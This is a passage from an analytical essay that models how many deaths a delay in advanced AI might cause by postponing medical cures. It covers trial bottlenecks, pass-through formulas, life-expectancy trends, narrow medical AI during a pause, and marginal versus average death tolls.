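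In all these cases, doctors could not start testing until the molecule existed, and each later phase followed the one before. If the AI had produced rentosertib a year later, patients would probably get it about a year later. These drugs came from AI far less capable than the advanced AI in the forecasts, and only a few companies were developing them. If thousands of AI-designed drugs were competing for the same patients and hospitals, many would have to wait to be tested.

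#### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei suggested that trials of very effective drugs could take a year. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that a trial's length has little to do with how good the drug is. It takes time to recruit 1,000 patients across ten sites, work out what regulators want, and ship vials that have to stay cold.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda is trying to bring to market, supports this objection. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. A trial with 25 patients in each group would probably have been enough to show a difference that large, but the phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026).

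Safety is one good reason for such large numbers. Takeda reported that 3% of patients on the drug and fewer than 1% on the placebo had serious medical problems in the first 16 weeks. With 100 patients in each group, that would be about three cases against one or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a smaller trial can be enough to prove a better drug's benefit, but doctors may still need a large one to find its harms. They may accept more uncertainty about harms if the drug cures a fatal disease, but psoriasis usually isn't fatal.

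Regulatory approval also takes time. Takeda announced the phase 3 results in December 2025, and the FDA began its review in September 2026. A decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is 15 months after the results, even with the FDA's faster "priority" review. The company Nimbus discovered the compound in 2020 using machine learning and physics-based simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

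In 2025, the FDA announced a voucher to shorten this last stage. It would cut the review of selected drugs from about a year to one or two months, but it would not shorten the trials.

#### Fewer failures

AI could save much more time by reducing the number of drugs that fail. Suppose that testing a drug takes six years and that scientists must learn from each failure before they can design the next attempt. If the third attempt works, the cure takes 18 years. An AI that got it right on the first attempt would cut that to six years without shortening any trial.

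There is still little evidence that drugs discovered by AI are more likely to work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that they have passed phase 1 more often than traditional drugs, but that this advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so passing it is weak evidence that a drug works. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI never got beyond an early trial. Advanced AI might do far better, since today's systems design molecules with a far from complete understanding of the disease.

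### COVID-19 vaccines

Even in the rush to end the COVID-19 pandemic, testing and approving a vaccine took many times as long as designing it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, a trial with about 30,000 people began in late July, and the United States authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months after it was designed.

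Moderna designed its vaccine in only a few days, and that speed mattered because later steps had to wait for the design. If the design had taken another two months, the first volunteer would have received the vaccine about two months later.

Later steps might have made up some of the lost time. The large trial could not produce a result until enough volunteers had caught the virus, and infections in the United States surged in the autumn. A trial that began a month later would still have overlapped with that surge, so its results might have come less than a month late.

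Governments paid companies to make Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. If approval had come a month later, factories would have spent that month adding to the stockpile, and health workers could then have used those doses as fast as they could give injections. People at the front of the queue would have waited a month longer, but someone who had to wait until summer for factories to make enough doses might have been vaccinated on the same day. Studies of Brazil's vaccination campaign showed that the number of lives an earlier start could have saved depended heavily on the supply of doses.

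Governments removed a bottleneck by having doses manufactured during testing, rather than afterwards as companies usually do, and accepted the risk of having to throw the doses away. Governments probably wouldn't take that risk for hundreds of AI-designed drugs, most of which might fail, unless the AI became very good at predicting which ones would work.

### Could advanced AI remove the bottlenecks?

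Forecasts based on today's clinical trials may underestimate AI's effect if it can invent a replacement for those trials. A reader replying to Asimov Press argued that the current system's slowness matters little if AI makes a century of scientific progress in 5 to 10 years, because that progress could include better simulations or lab-grown organs for testing drugs. The reader pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann's work on the digital computer helped others discover a great many drugs, though he never discovered one himself.

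If this is right, cures will come sooner, but a delay in AI will also cause more deaths. Suppose that advanced AI in the running example could create the missing trial capacity within two years of arriving. Without a delay, the trial starts in year 6 instead of year 8, and the cure comes in year 9. With the five-year delay, AI arrives in year 9, after the hospitals have expanded on their own, so the cure still comes in year 12. The delay now holds back the cure by three years and causes 90 million deaths.

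| How the trial gets its capacity | Cure without the delay | Cure with a five-year AI delay | Deaths attributed to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals expand by year 8, with or without AI | year 11 | year 12 | 30 million |
| Hospitals expand by year 8, or AI does it within two years of arriving if that is sooner | year 9 | year 12 | 90 million |
| AI provides it as soon as it arrives | year 7 | year 12 | 150 million |
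| Hospitals start a four-year expansion when the AI arrives | year 11 | year 16 | 150 million |

AI could arrive later without delaying cures only if it is bad at removing a bottleneck that people are going to remove without it. People who are very optimistic about AI and people who think hospitals will do nothing until it arrives should therefore agree on how many deaths a delay would cause.

Advanced AI could probably save most of the trial time that has nothing to do with biology. In the rentosertib trial, patients take the drug for one year, but the whole trial lasts about three. An AI that found suitable patients in medical records, prepared the paperwork and coordinated hundreds of centres might bring the total closer to one year, the figure Amodei suggested. Javorsky thinks today's AI can already make trials more efficient. If so, some of this saving doesn't depend on the AI that a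 pause would delay.

Replacing the remaining year would be much harder. To check that a simulation accurately predicts a drug's effects after a year, researchers would have to compare it with patients who have taken drugs for a year. For drugs that resemble existing ones, records of old trials could provide many of these comparisons. For an entirely new kind of treatment, such as one that reverses ageing, there would be no records, and regulators would have good reason to insist on a trial in people. Regulators and legislators would also have to agree to any change, and they may take years to trust a simulation even if it is accurate.

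In the running example, a toll between 30 million and 150 million therefore seems more plausible than either extreme. It should be closer to 150 million for diseases in which a short trial can show a clear benefit, because patients are then waiting mostly for the AI's discovery. It should be lower for diseases in which scientists need decades of data and have already started collecting it.

### Using the delay to prepare

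A delay can also shorten the wait between the AI's arrival and the cure. Suppose that during the five-year delay in the running example, governments open more trial centres, which speeds up recruitment and cuts the trial from three years to two. The AI arrives in year 9 and the cure in year 11, the same year as without the delay, so no extra deaths occur. If the trial took one year, the cure would come in year 10 and the delay would save 30 million lives.

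However, this counts in favour of the delay only if governments wouldn't have opened the centres without it. If they were going to open them by year 8 anyway, the delay pushes the cure back from year 10 to year 11, and the toll is 30 million again.

A pause in AI would give governments more time to prepare, and some of the money that now goes to AI companies might return to medicine. Javorsky notes that biotechnology's share of investment is at a 20-year low while AI companies raise record sums. But a pause would also remove the urgency. During the pandemic, governments paid for factories because people were dying and vaccines were on the way. Having many promising drugs and nowhere to test them would put similar pressure on officials. Without that pressure, hospitals might put off their plans to expand. If they expanded in year 11 instead of year 8, the cure would come in year 14, three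 years late, and 90 million people would die because of the delay.

The slowest preparations could matter most. In the earlier example of a ten-year study of ageing volunteers, suppose that nobody would start the study until advanced AI identified the need for it in year 4. The data would be ready in year 14, and after a three-year trial the cure would come in year 17. If a five-year pause led a government to start the study today, the data would be ready in year 10, a year after the delayed AI, and the cure would come in year 13. Starting the study early would bring the cure four years sooner and save 120 million lives. The pause would contribute only by prompting the early start, since a government that started the study today without pausing AI would also have the cure in year 13.

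## How much would medicine advance while the AI is delayed?

Medical progress would continue during a delay in advanced AI, through human research and the AI tools that remained available. This parallel progress would leave the AI less work to do when it arrived, so a cure would be delayed by less time than the AI was. That is a reason to think that a pause would cause fewer deaths than the simple multiplication suggests. But if advanced AI would speed up medicine as much as its supporters expect, parallel progress would lower the toll by much less than one might guess.

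### One cure at two speeds

Suppose a cure needs W years of work at today's pace. Research runs at speed v0 until advanced AI arrives in year A, and at speed v1 afterwards, where today's speed is 1.

1. By year A, researchers have done v0 × A years' worth of the work.
2. That leaves W − v0 × A.
3. At the new speed, the rest takes (W − v0 × A) / v1 years.

cure arrives in year A + (W − v0 × A) / v1

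If the AI comes a year later, the first term grows by 1 and the second shrinks by v0/v1, because researchers used the extra year to get some of the work done. Each year of delay in AI therefore postpones the cure by:

pass-through = 1 − v0/v1

Suppose a cure needs 50 years of work at today's pace, and advanced AI makes research ten times as fast, as in Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If the AI arrives in year 3, it finishes the remaining 47 years of work in 4.7 years, and the cure comes in year 7.7. If it arrives in year 8, it finishes the remaining 42 years of work in 4.2 years, and the cure comes in year 12.2. The five-year delay in AI therefore postpones the cure by 4.5 years. In the running example, this lowers the number of deaths attributed to the delay from 150 million to 135 million.

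Five years of human effort have saved only six months, because the AI would have done the same work in six months.

The size of the task doesn't affect how late the cure comes in this example. A cure that needed 100 years of work would come in year 12.7 without the delay and in year 17.2 with it, which is again 4.5 years late. Adding a trial of fixed length at the end wouldn't change that gap.

The toll depends heavily on the two speeds. If advanced AI only doubled the pace of research, the 50-year cure would come in year 26.5 without the delay and in year 29 with it. The pass-through would be 0.5 and the toll 75 million. If tools available during the pause tripled today's pace and advanced AI would have multiplied it by ten, the pass-through would be 0.7 and the toll 105 million. The table gives the pass-through for these and a few other pairs of speeds.

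| Pace of research during the delay | Advanced AI doubles today's pace | Advanced AI gives ten times today's pace | Advanced AI gives a hundred times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Today's | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Three times today's | 0 | 0.7 | 0.97 |

The more someone expects advanced AI to speed up medicine, the closer the one-to-one assumption comes to the truth, because human researchers would make up for a smaller share of AI's absence. A person who thinks AI will make medicine advance a hundred times faster can use the simple multiplication almost without correction, even if human medicine is doing well. Someone who shares Javorsky's view that intelligence isn't what medicine lacks should expect a lower pass-through, and probably fewer preventable deaths to begin with.

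The formula overstates how late a cure would be if researchers would finish it before the delayed AI arrived. Suppose advanced AI works at ten times today's pace and is delayed from year 3 to year 8. A cure that needs six years of work at today's pace would come in year 6 instead of year 3.3, making it 2.7 years late rather than the formula's 4.5. A cure that needs two years of work would come in year 2 either way. If the 30 million preventable deaths are spread evenly over cures that need 0 to 50 years of work, the average cure is 4 years late and the toll is 120 million.

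An estimate can also account for parallel progress by letting yearly deaths fall during the delay, as an earlier version of the running example did. Using both methods would subtract the same progress twice and make the toll too low.

### How fast is medicine advancing now?

The number of deaths is a bad measure of medical progress, because it rises as the population grows and ages even when medicine is improving. Demographers instead use the death rate at each age, or life expectancy, which combines those rates into one number.

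The world has done very well by these measures. According to *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, life expectancy at birth rose from 56 years in 1970 to 73 in 2019, while death rates at given ages fell to the lowest in history. The median age at death rose from 69 to 76 and is projected to reach 82 in 2050. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* reports that life expectancy rose by 6.5 years over two decades, and healthy life expectancy by 5.4 years. Life expectancy rose most in Rwanda, Malawi, Burundi, Ethiopia and Zambia, by around a year per calendar year.

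Much of the gain in the poorest countries probably came from treatments and public health measures that richer countries already had. Because that kind of progress needs no new discoveries, it could continue during a pause in AI and would leave fewer deaths for AI-derived medicine to prevent.

Rich countries are a better guide to progress from new medicine. In many of them, life expectancy began to rise much more slowly in about 2012, and in some years it fell, according to *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*. The slowdown began well before COVID-19 and resumed from 2022. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* attributes the gains of the preceding decades mostly to fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease and some cancers, partly because fewer people smoked or had high blood pressure. The long fall in cardiovascular deaths has since slowed in many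 rich countries, according to *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries*.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast the remaining deaths among people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, average length of life in the longest-lived country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For the later generations, the forecast gain is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, depending on the method, which is 37% to 52% less. On these forecasts, no generation born by 2000 will live to 100 on average.

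The slowdown comes mostly from child mortality, so it doesn't show that medicine is advancing at half its former speed. In Switzerland, often the leading country, ages 0 to 5 account for 54% of the slowdown, because so few small children now die there that little remains to be gained. Among people over 60, the gain shrinks only from 0.11 to 0.09 years per year of birth, which accounts for 5% of the slowdown. AI-derived medicine would mostly save older people, and for them the forecast pace is about four-fifths of the old one.

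These forecasts extend past trends, so they leave out breakthroughs. Several of the methods also gave forecasts that were too low when Andrade and colleagues tested them against the recorded deaths of people born between 1919 and 1938. To see how much this might matter, they doubled the forecast decline in death rates at every age. The Swiss gain then rose from 0.2 to 0.32 years per year of birth, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier generations, although the gain among people over 60 almost doubled.

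The pace of human medicine during the delay affects the death toll much less if advanced AI would make medicine advance ten times as fast as today than if it would only double the pace. In the tenfold case, the five-year delay causes 138 million deaths if human medicine advances at four-fifths of its present speed, about 143 million at half speed, and 120 million at double speed. In the doubling case, the same three speeds give 90 million deaths, about 113 million, and none.

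### Would slowing ageing need advanced AI?

A steady trend may be the wrong basis for this estimate, because the largest gains would come from slowing ageing itself, which human researchers might achieve suddenly or not at all.

In October 2024, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century unless someone can slow biological ageing. They examined data from 1990 to 2019 for countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy rose, though more slowly recently, and maximum lifespan didn't change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). According to TIME, Olshansky's explanation is that clean water, vaccines, drugs and surgery have nearly reached their full effect. Any further large gain would need treatments that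 act on ageing, and those don't exist yet.

William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing at Harvard, accepts the record but worries that readers will take Olshansky and colleagues' paper as a reason not to fund ambitious research. Nobody in those thirty years rolled out a treatment meant to slow ageing, so we can't tell from the data whether one would work. Olshansky and colleagues themselves wrote that the limits "are not brick walls".

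The demographers Jdanov and Jasilionis replied in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* that further progress will be hard but that more hopeful scenarios deserve attention too. They point to history and to groups within countries that already live much longer than average. History gives reason to be cautious about predicting limits. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* recounts that women's life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000. Demographers used that record to dispute earlier predictions, some of them Olshansky's, that biology would soon cap the gains.

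Laboratory results also give some grounds for hope. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and researchers have extended the lives of other animals by clearing worn-out cells or partly resetting old cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in the biology of cancer cells, is much more doubtful. It argues that the body is so interconnected that holding back ageing without serious side effects would be extremely hard.

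If the doubters are right that people are making no progress against ageing, v0 is close to zero for the most valuable treatments and the pass-through is close to 1. Pessimism about human longevity research therefore raises the estimated number of deaths from delaying AI, as long as AI could succeed where people fail. If people are failing because of an obstacle that no amount of research can overcome, these deaths aren't preventable and shouldn't be counted.

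### When one team is held back, do others step in?

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In the late 1970s, scientists at the American company Merck and the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo independently isolated the same cholesterol-lowering compound, lovastatin, from different moulds. If either had missed it, the other would have made it known within a year or so. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, discussed in the last section, was authorised in the US a week after Pfizer and BioNTech's. If Moderna had been two months late, the resulting deaths would have been among people whom Pfizer's limited supply couldn't reach.

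Research fields can also recover from the loss of a leader. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists while they were alive.

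This evidence suggests that holding back one laboratory, or one AI company's medical programme, delays discoveries by much less than that team's own lead. We can infer much less from it about a worldwide pause. Merck and a rival ten months behind it have the same microscopes and training, whereas a worldwide pause would keep advanced AI from every team at once. The work would then fall to human researchers, whose pace the model already includes as v0. If one of ten equal teams drops out, the field loses a tenth of its effort, but if all ten go without a tool that would have made them ten times as fast, the field loses nine-tenths of what they could have done.

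Lists of simultaneous discoveries are also a biased sample, because they omit any finding that nobody else would have made for thirty years. For example, anyone could have followed up the early clue about the schizophrenia drug, yet patients waited about three decades for it.

### Can today's AI fill the gap?

Even if the most advanced AI is paused, human researchers could still use existing AI tools, or new ones built only for medicine, and v0 might then be well above 1.

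Nobody has measured how much existing AI speeds up medicine as a whole, but figures from Insilico Medicine allow a rough guess. The company reports reaching a candidate drug in 13 months, compared with an industry norm of two and a half to four years. If testing and review take another seven years, a drug needs about 8.1 years in all instead of 9.5 to 11, which is 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Tripling the pace would require AI that also shortened trials or greatly reduced the share of drugs that fail in them.

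#### The case for medical AI during a pause

Some people who want a pause think medicine could do far better than this during one, and might even speed up for a while. They think the dangerous part of AI development is mainly using AI to build better AI, and that predicting protein structures or proving theorems isn't dangerous in that way. AI models are good at what they're trained on, and developers now spend enormous sums training them to write software and do AI research. Pausing only that work would free money, chips and staff for other projects, and biology would be an obvious choice. One supporter guesses that a model as expensive as today's best, but trained only for biology, could be 10 to 100 times as capable in that field.

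That standard is demanding in the example of the 50-year cure. Without a delay, the cure comes in year 7.7. To match that date without advanced AI, researchers would have to work at 6.5 times today's pace, starting now. A model ten times better at biology wouldn't necessarily make them that fast, for the same reasons that designing molecules faster speeds up drug development only slightly. People who favour this kind of pause mostly accept that science would fall behind in the long run, since the specialised models would stop benefiting from improvements in general ones. They also admit that the pause would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to know what goes into every large training run, and companies could argue that practice in machine-learning research makes a model better at biology.

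#### How far can a medical model go?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt dangerous AI advances. Its paper *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers what the safest possible medical AI project might look like. In its scenario, a single international centre does all the world's frontier research and must stop at the first sign of danger. A weak AI would translate only the biological facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language. The centre would then train a second AI on those facts, so that this AI learned nothing about computer programming, human psychology or the people who might switch it off.

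MIRI thinks such a system might produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before any warning sign appeared. But it doesn't think anyone could keep improving the system at medicine alone. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", it writes, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually become more generally intelligent. It adds that its staff would trust about ten people at most to run the project. It recommends shutting down frontier development instead of trying.

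If MIRI's hopeful guess is right, a carefully limited medical AI could prevent much of the death toll of a pause. But the pause MIRI recommends wouldn't include that project, so an estimate of its death toll has to leave out any cures such an AI might find.

Others doubt that narrow tools would advance medicine much during a pause. The AI biologists that Piper and Amodei forecast would need general skills, such as writing software and dealing with regulators, and a pause would hold those back. One opponent of pausing compares it to stopping electricity in 1880, when it was only one technology among many but most later ones would come to depend on it. By contrast, a reader of Bostrom's paper on timing objected that people wrongly treat the choice as superintelligence or nothing, when AI with much less autonomy and generality could bring very large benefits.

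AI for biology could also be dangerous. A model as good with virus genomes as GPT-4 was with language could help someone design a devastating pathogen. Governments worried enough to pause general-purpose AI might well restrict such models too, and those restrictions would then cover the tools meant to keep medicine advancing during the delay.

#### What exactly does the pause stop?

The death toll therefore depends on what the pause forbids. A rule that forbids only the training of new frontier models leaves hospitals and drug companies free to use existing ones, and they might spend years learning what those models can do. Many proposals would instead limit the supply of advanced chips, which is easier to check but would also make medical models more expensive to train. A limit might not always have that effect, because without one, the leading AI companies might outbid everyone else, including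 biologists, for chips as they race each other.

The table shows how much this could matter in the running example. In every row, medicine advances at ten times today's pace once advanced AI arrives. The paces during the five-year delay are invented.

| What the pause does | Pace during the delay | Pass-through | Deaths attributed to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only AI that improves AI, and companies turn to biology | 5 | 0.5 | 75 million |
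| Stops new frontier models, while existing ones spread through medicine | 3 | 0.7 | 105 million |
| Also limits chips, including those for medical models | 1.5 | 0.85 | about 128 million |
| Also forbids most new uses of AI in biology | 1 | 0.9 | 135 million |

A pause could even make medicine advance more slowly than it does today, if it took away tools that researchers already rely on. An advocate who proposes the strictest pause for the sake of safety can't fairly cite the death toll estimated for the mildest one.

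### How likely is a breakthrough without superintelligence?

Bostrom's main models assume a constant death rate until superintelligence is launched. In a section on shifting mortality rates, he considers a change in that rate around the time superintelligence becomes possible. AI just short of superintelligence might lead to medical breakthroughs, but he doubts that they would cut deaths quickly, since most new treatments need long trials and then years to spread around the world. The same AI might also help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a war. If death rates change suddenly at that point, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall.

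He acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing would change his assessment. Such a treatment might come from AI below the level of superintelligence, from specialised use of more advanced AI without fully releasing it, or from research that doesn't use AI. He finds this more plausible if advanced AI is several decades away.

To see how much medical progress during a delay would matter, Bostrom reruns his model with the yearly risk of death falling from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 once the AI is ready but before anyone launches it. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically if future years are discounted at 3%. At 1.5%, it can get much longer when the AI is still very risky. If the yearly risk of death instead doubles to 1 in 20, the best pause gets somewhat shorter.

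These two cases change the number of deaths from waiting far more than they change the best time to launch. In the first case, ordinary medicine has already lowered the risk of death to the level that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. Waiting then causes no extra deaths, and the remaining reasons to launch concern quality of life. In the second case, each year of waiting causes about twice as many deaths as before.

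So a lot depends on how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader objected that Bostrom never says. His paper works through eight scenarios for progress in AI safety and several discount rates, but treats longer lives without superintelligence as a side case. When someone else pointed to the section on shifting mortality, the reader answered that it covers how a fall in death rates would change the best launch date, but not how probable a fall is in the next 20 to 40 years. Results that favour an early launch therefore rest on the unargued assumption that this probability is close to zero.

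The objection seems right, and even a rough figure would help. In the running example, with advanced AI at ten times today's pace, the toll of a five-year delay is 135 million deaths. A breakthrough that did everything the AI would have done, by the same date, would reduce that to zero. A 10% chance of a breakthrough would therefore lower the expected toll to about 122 million at best, and a 50% chance to about 68 million. But for a five-year delay, the breakthrough would have to come within a few years and reach patients quickly. Trends in life expectancy show no sign of that, so a probability well below 50% seems reasonable. A low probability would be much harder to defend for a delay of several decades.

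Bostrom's reply gave no numbers, as he admitted. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile for people now alive. But he wrote that technical progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would struggle to make a difference worldwide. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress, and he took this as one more reason why any pause should come as late as possible.

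A late pause gives researchers better tools while they wait. If AI just short of the advanced kind had already brought medicine to six times today's pace, and advanced AI would bring it to ten times, a five-year pause at that point would have a pass-through of 0.4 and lead to 60 million deaths. The same pause begun today, with research continuing at today's pace, would lead to 135 million. Bostrom's doubt about slow trials doesn't remove this advantage. A drug discovered during the pause may save nobody until the pause is over, but its trials will have started sooner than if researchers had waited for advanced AI to find it.

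## Does each further year of delay cost as many lives as the last?

Suppose a pause in advanced AI has lasted five years, and a government must decide whether to renew it for a sixth. It can't undo the first five years, so it needs to know how many more deaths a sixth would cause. This is the marginal death toll of delay. The total death toll is all the deaths the delay causes, and the average death toll is that total divided by the length of the delay.

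If every year of delay causes the same number of deaths, the average per year equals the marginal number, meaning the deaths added by one more year. Otherwise, confusing the two can lead to large errors. In the earlier example where advanced AI had four years of slack, because hospitals had no room for a trial, a five-year delay caused 30 million deaths, or six million a year on average. Another five years would cause 150 million more, because the slack is gone and each further year delays the cure by a full year. Someone who relied on the average would expect only 30 million more.

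Applying Barnett's ten-year average of 68 million deaths a year to a two-year pause is a much smaller error of this kind. It gives 136 million deaths, but Barnett forecasts that deaths will rise over the decade, with about 128 million in the first two years.

### A ceiling on the total

In the earlier example, a cure needs 50 years of work at today's pace, and advanced AI arrives in year 3 and works ten times as fast. Each year of delay, whether the first, the tenth or the fortieth, postpones the cure by 0.9 years and so leads to 27 million more deaths.

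But in year 50, human researchers finish the cure without advanced AI, and any further delay causes no more deaths. Without a delay, the cure would have come in year 7.7, so a delay can postpone it by at most 42.3 years (50 − 7.7) and cause at most 42.3 × 30 million, or about 1.27 billion, deaths. A century-long ban on advanced AI would therefore cause no more deaths than a 47-year ban. Multiplying 30 million by 100 would give 3 billion, which is too high.

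The number of deaths added by each further year of delay drops suddenly from 27 million to zero only because the example has a single cure. Suppose instead that the 30 million preventable deaths are spread evenly over cures that need anywhere from 0 to 50 years of work. People find the easy cures early, and further delay then affects only the cures they haven't found. In year 3, another year of delay adds about 25 million deaths. By year 25, people have found half of the cures, and another year adds 13.5 million. The total can't exceed about 600 million deaths, less than half the maximum for a single cure.

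The number of deaths caused by the delay has an upper limit only if people would eventually find the cures without advanced AI. Otherwise, it keeps growing for as long as the delay lasts.

### When ordinary medicine speeds up

The number of deaths from each further year of delay also changes if human researchers get faster during the delay. Suppose their pace doubles every ten years, while advanced AI works at ten times today's human pace whenever it arrives.

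1. In year t, human research runs at 2^(t/10) times today's pace. That is 1.23 times in year 3, 2.46 times in year 13 and 4 times in year 20.
2. As before, the pass-through is 1 minus the human pace divided by the AI's pace of 10. It is 0.88 in year 3, 0.75 in year 13 and 0.60 in year 20.

To find out when the marginal cost reaches zero, add up the work that people do without advanced AI:

work done by year t = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1) = 14.4 × (2^(t/10) − 1)

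They do 14.4 of the 50 years' worth of work in the first decade and 28.9 in the second, which leaves 6.7. At slightly more than four times today's pace, the rest takes another 1.6 years. The cure therefore comes in about year 21.6 even without advanced AI, and delaying the AI beyond that date causes no additional deaths.

The table gives deaths from delay, in millions. Its last column uses the pass-through at the moment the delay reaches the stated length.

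| Delay so far | AI arrives | Cure arrives | Total cost | Average cost per year | Marginal cost of a further year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 3 | year 7.7 | 0 | – | 26 |
| 5 years | year 8 | year 11.9 | 128 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 years | year 13 | year 15.9 | 247 | 25 | 23 |
| 15 years | year 18 | year 19.4 | 353 | 24 | 20 |
| 20 years | year 23 | year 21.6 | 418 | 21 | 0 |
| 40 years | year 43 | year 21.6 | 418 | 10 | 0 |

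After 20 years of delay, the pause would have caused an average of 21 million deaths a year, but this would be no reason to end it, because patients would already have the cure. For short delays, the average is a much better guide to how many deaths another year would cause. Even after ten years, it is only about two million too high.

Each further year of delay adds fewer deaths in this example because human research speeds up while the AI's speed stays fixed. If advanced AI instead multiplied by ten whatever pace medicine had reached, the pass-through would rise from 0.71 in year 3 to 0.83 in year 13 and 0.89 in year 20. An AI that arrived later would work faster and so make up some of the lost time. It would make up more when more work was left, so the early years of delay would add fewer deaths than the later ones. The number added by further delay would still drop to zero in year 21.6.

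### Why later years might cost fewer lives

#### Ordinary medicine saves people first

Bostrom gives an extreme example of how better treatments could make a long delay less deadly. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because they would be less likely to die during that wait than in ten years at today's death rates.

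If the risk of death itself falls by 90% at the end of year 5, a person living through a 50-year period faces five years at the full risk and 45 at a tenth of it, equivalent to 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 years at the full risk. With Bostrom's usual risk of 1 in 40 a year, about 21% of people would die during the 50 years. At today's rates, 22% would die in ten years and 71% in 50.

In the running example, suppose ordinary medicine starts preventing 90% of the preventable deaths after five years. Each of the first five years of delay then causes 30 million deaths, and each later year causes 3 million. A 50-year delay causes 285 million deaths, or 5.7 million a year on average. That average is less than a fifth of the figure for the first year and almost twice the figure for the last.

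To produce these numbers, a treatment would have to cut old people's yearly risk of death by 90%, either by making them younger or by protecting them from the diseases of old age. Slowing ageing to a tenth of its present speed would not be enough, because an 80-year-old who almost stopped ageing would still face about the same risk of death each year as an 80-year-old does now.

Bostrom also notes that the best launch date can change as soon as people foresee the fall in death rates. The number of deaths caused by another year of delay, however, doesn't fall until patients get the treatment.

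#### Someone finds another route to the cure

A longer delay gives people more time to find a cure without advanced AI. Suppose they have a 3% chance each year of finding one by any method. The expected number of deaths from a further year of delay, estimated at the start of the delay, then falls from 30 million to 22 million after ten years and 6.5 million after 50. The expected total never exceeds a billion, however long the delay lasts.

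However, if a government reaches year ten without such a breakthrough, another year of delay will lead to the full 30 million deaths. The figure of 22 million no longer applies, because it includes a 26% chance that the cure has already come, and the government knows it hasn't.

#### Fewer of today's people are left

Bostrom counts only people alive now and assumes their risk of death stays constant. As that group shrinks, annual deaths fall by about 2.5% a year, so each further year of delay adds fewer deaths than the last.

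For real people, the number of those now alive who die in each further year of delay should rise for several decades before it falls. Without new medicine, almost all of the 8.2 billion people now alive will die within a century, an average of about 82 million a year. This is well above the present number of deaths, so yearly deaths in the group must rise. Bostrom points out that old people have the most to lose from waiting, while young people can safely wait longer. But the young get older during the delay, and their risk of death rises.

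### Why later years might cost more lives

#### More people reach old age

Yearly deaths in the whole population will probably rise too. Ritchie and Mathieu, in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated), report 63 million deaths and 132 million births in 2025. Births should stay at around 135 million a year for two decades and then slowly decline, while deaths keep rising until they match births and the population stops growing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion people. By then, yearly deaths would be close to twice today's number.

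*Global Shifts in Mortality and Health from 1970 to 2050* projects that deaths per thousand people will also rise, because the population is ageing. The median age was 20 in 1970 and 29 in 2019, and it should reach 36 by 2050.

The world's population may peak much earlier than the United Nations expects. Red Star News's *New study: global fertility may fall below replacement level in 2026* (2026), published in Chinese, describes a forecast by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague that it will peak at 9 billion in 2056. The two forecasts differ mostly in how many children they expect people to have, which has little effect on the number of deaths over the next few decades. The United Nations expects people aged 80 or above, all of whom are already alive today, to account for more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995.

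Suppose annual preventable deaths start at 30 million and rise by half a million each year. The number of deaths from a further year of delay is then the pass-through multiplied by the number of preventable deaths in the year when the cure would arrive. The table shows this number, in millions, for the cure that needs 50 years of work.

| AI arrives | Steady human research, constant preventable deaths | Steady human research, rising preventable deaths | Human research doubles every decade, constant preventable deaths | Human research doubles every decade, rising preventable deaths |
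|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 27 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Year 13 | 27 | 35 | 23 | 29 |
| Year 20 | 27 | 37 | 18 | 24 |

If human research continues at a steady pace, ageing makes each year of delay add more deaths than the one before. If the pace of research doubles every decade, each further year still adds fewer deaths than the last, but ageing slows the decline.

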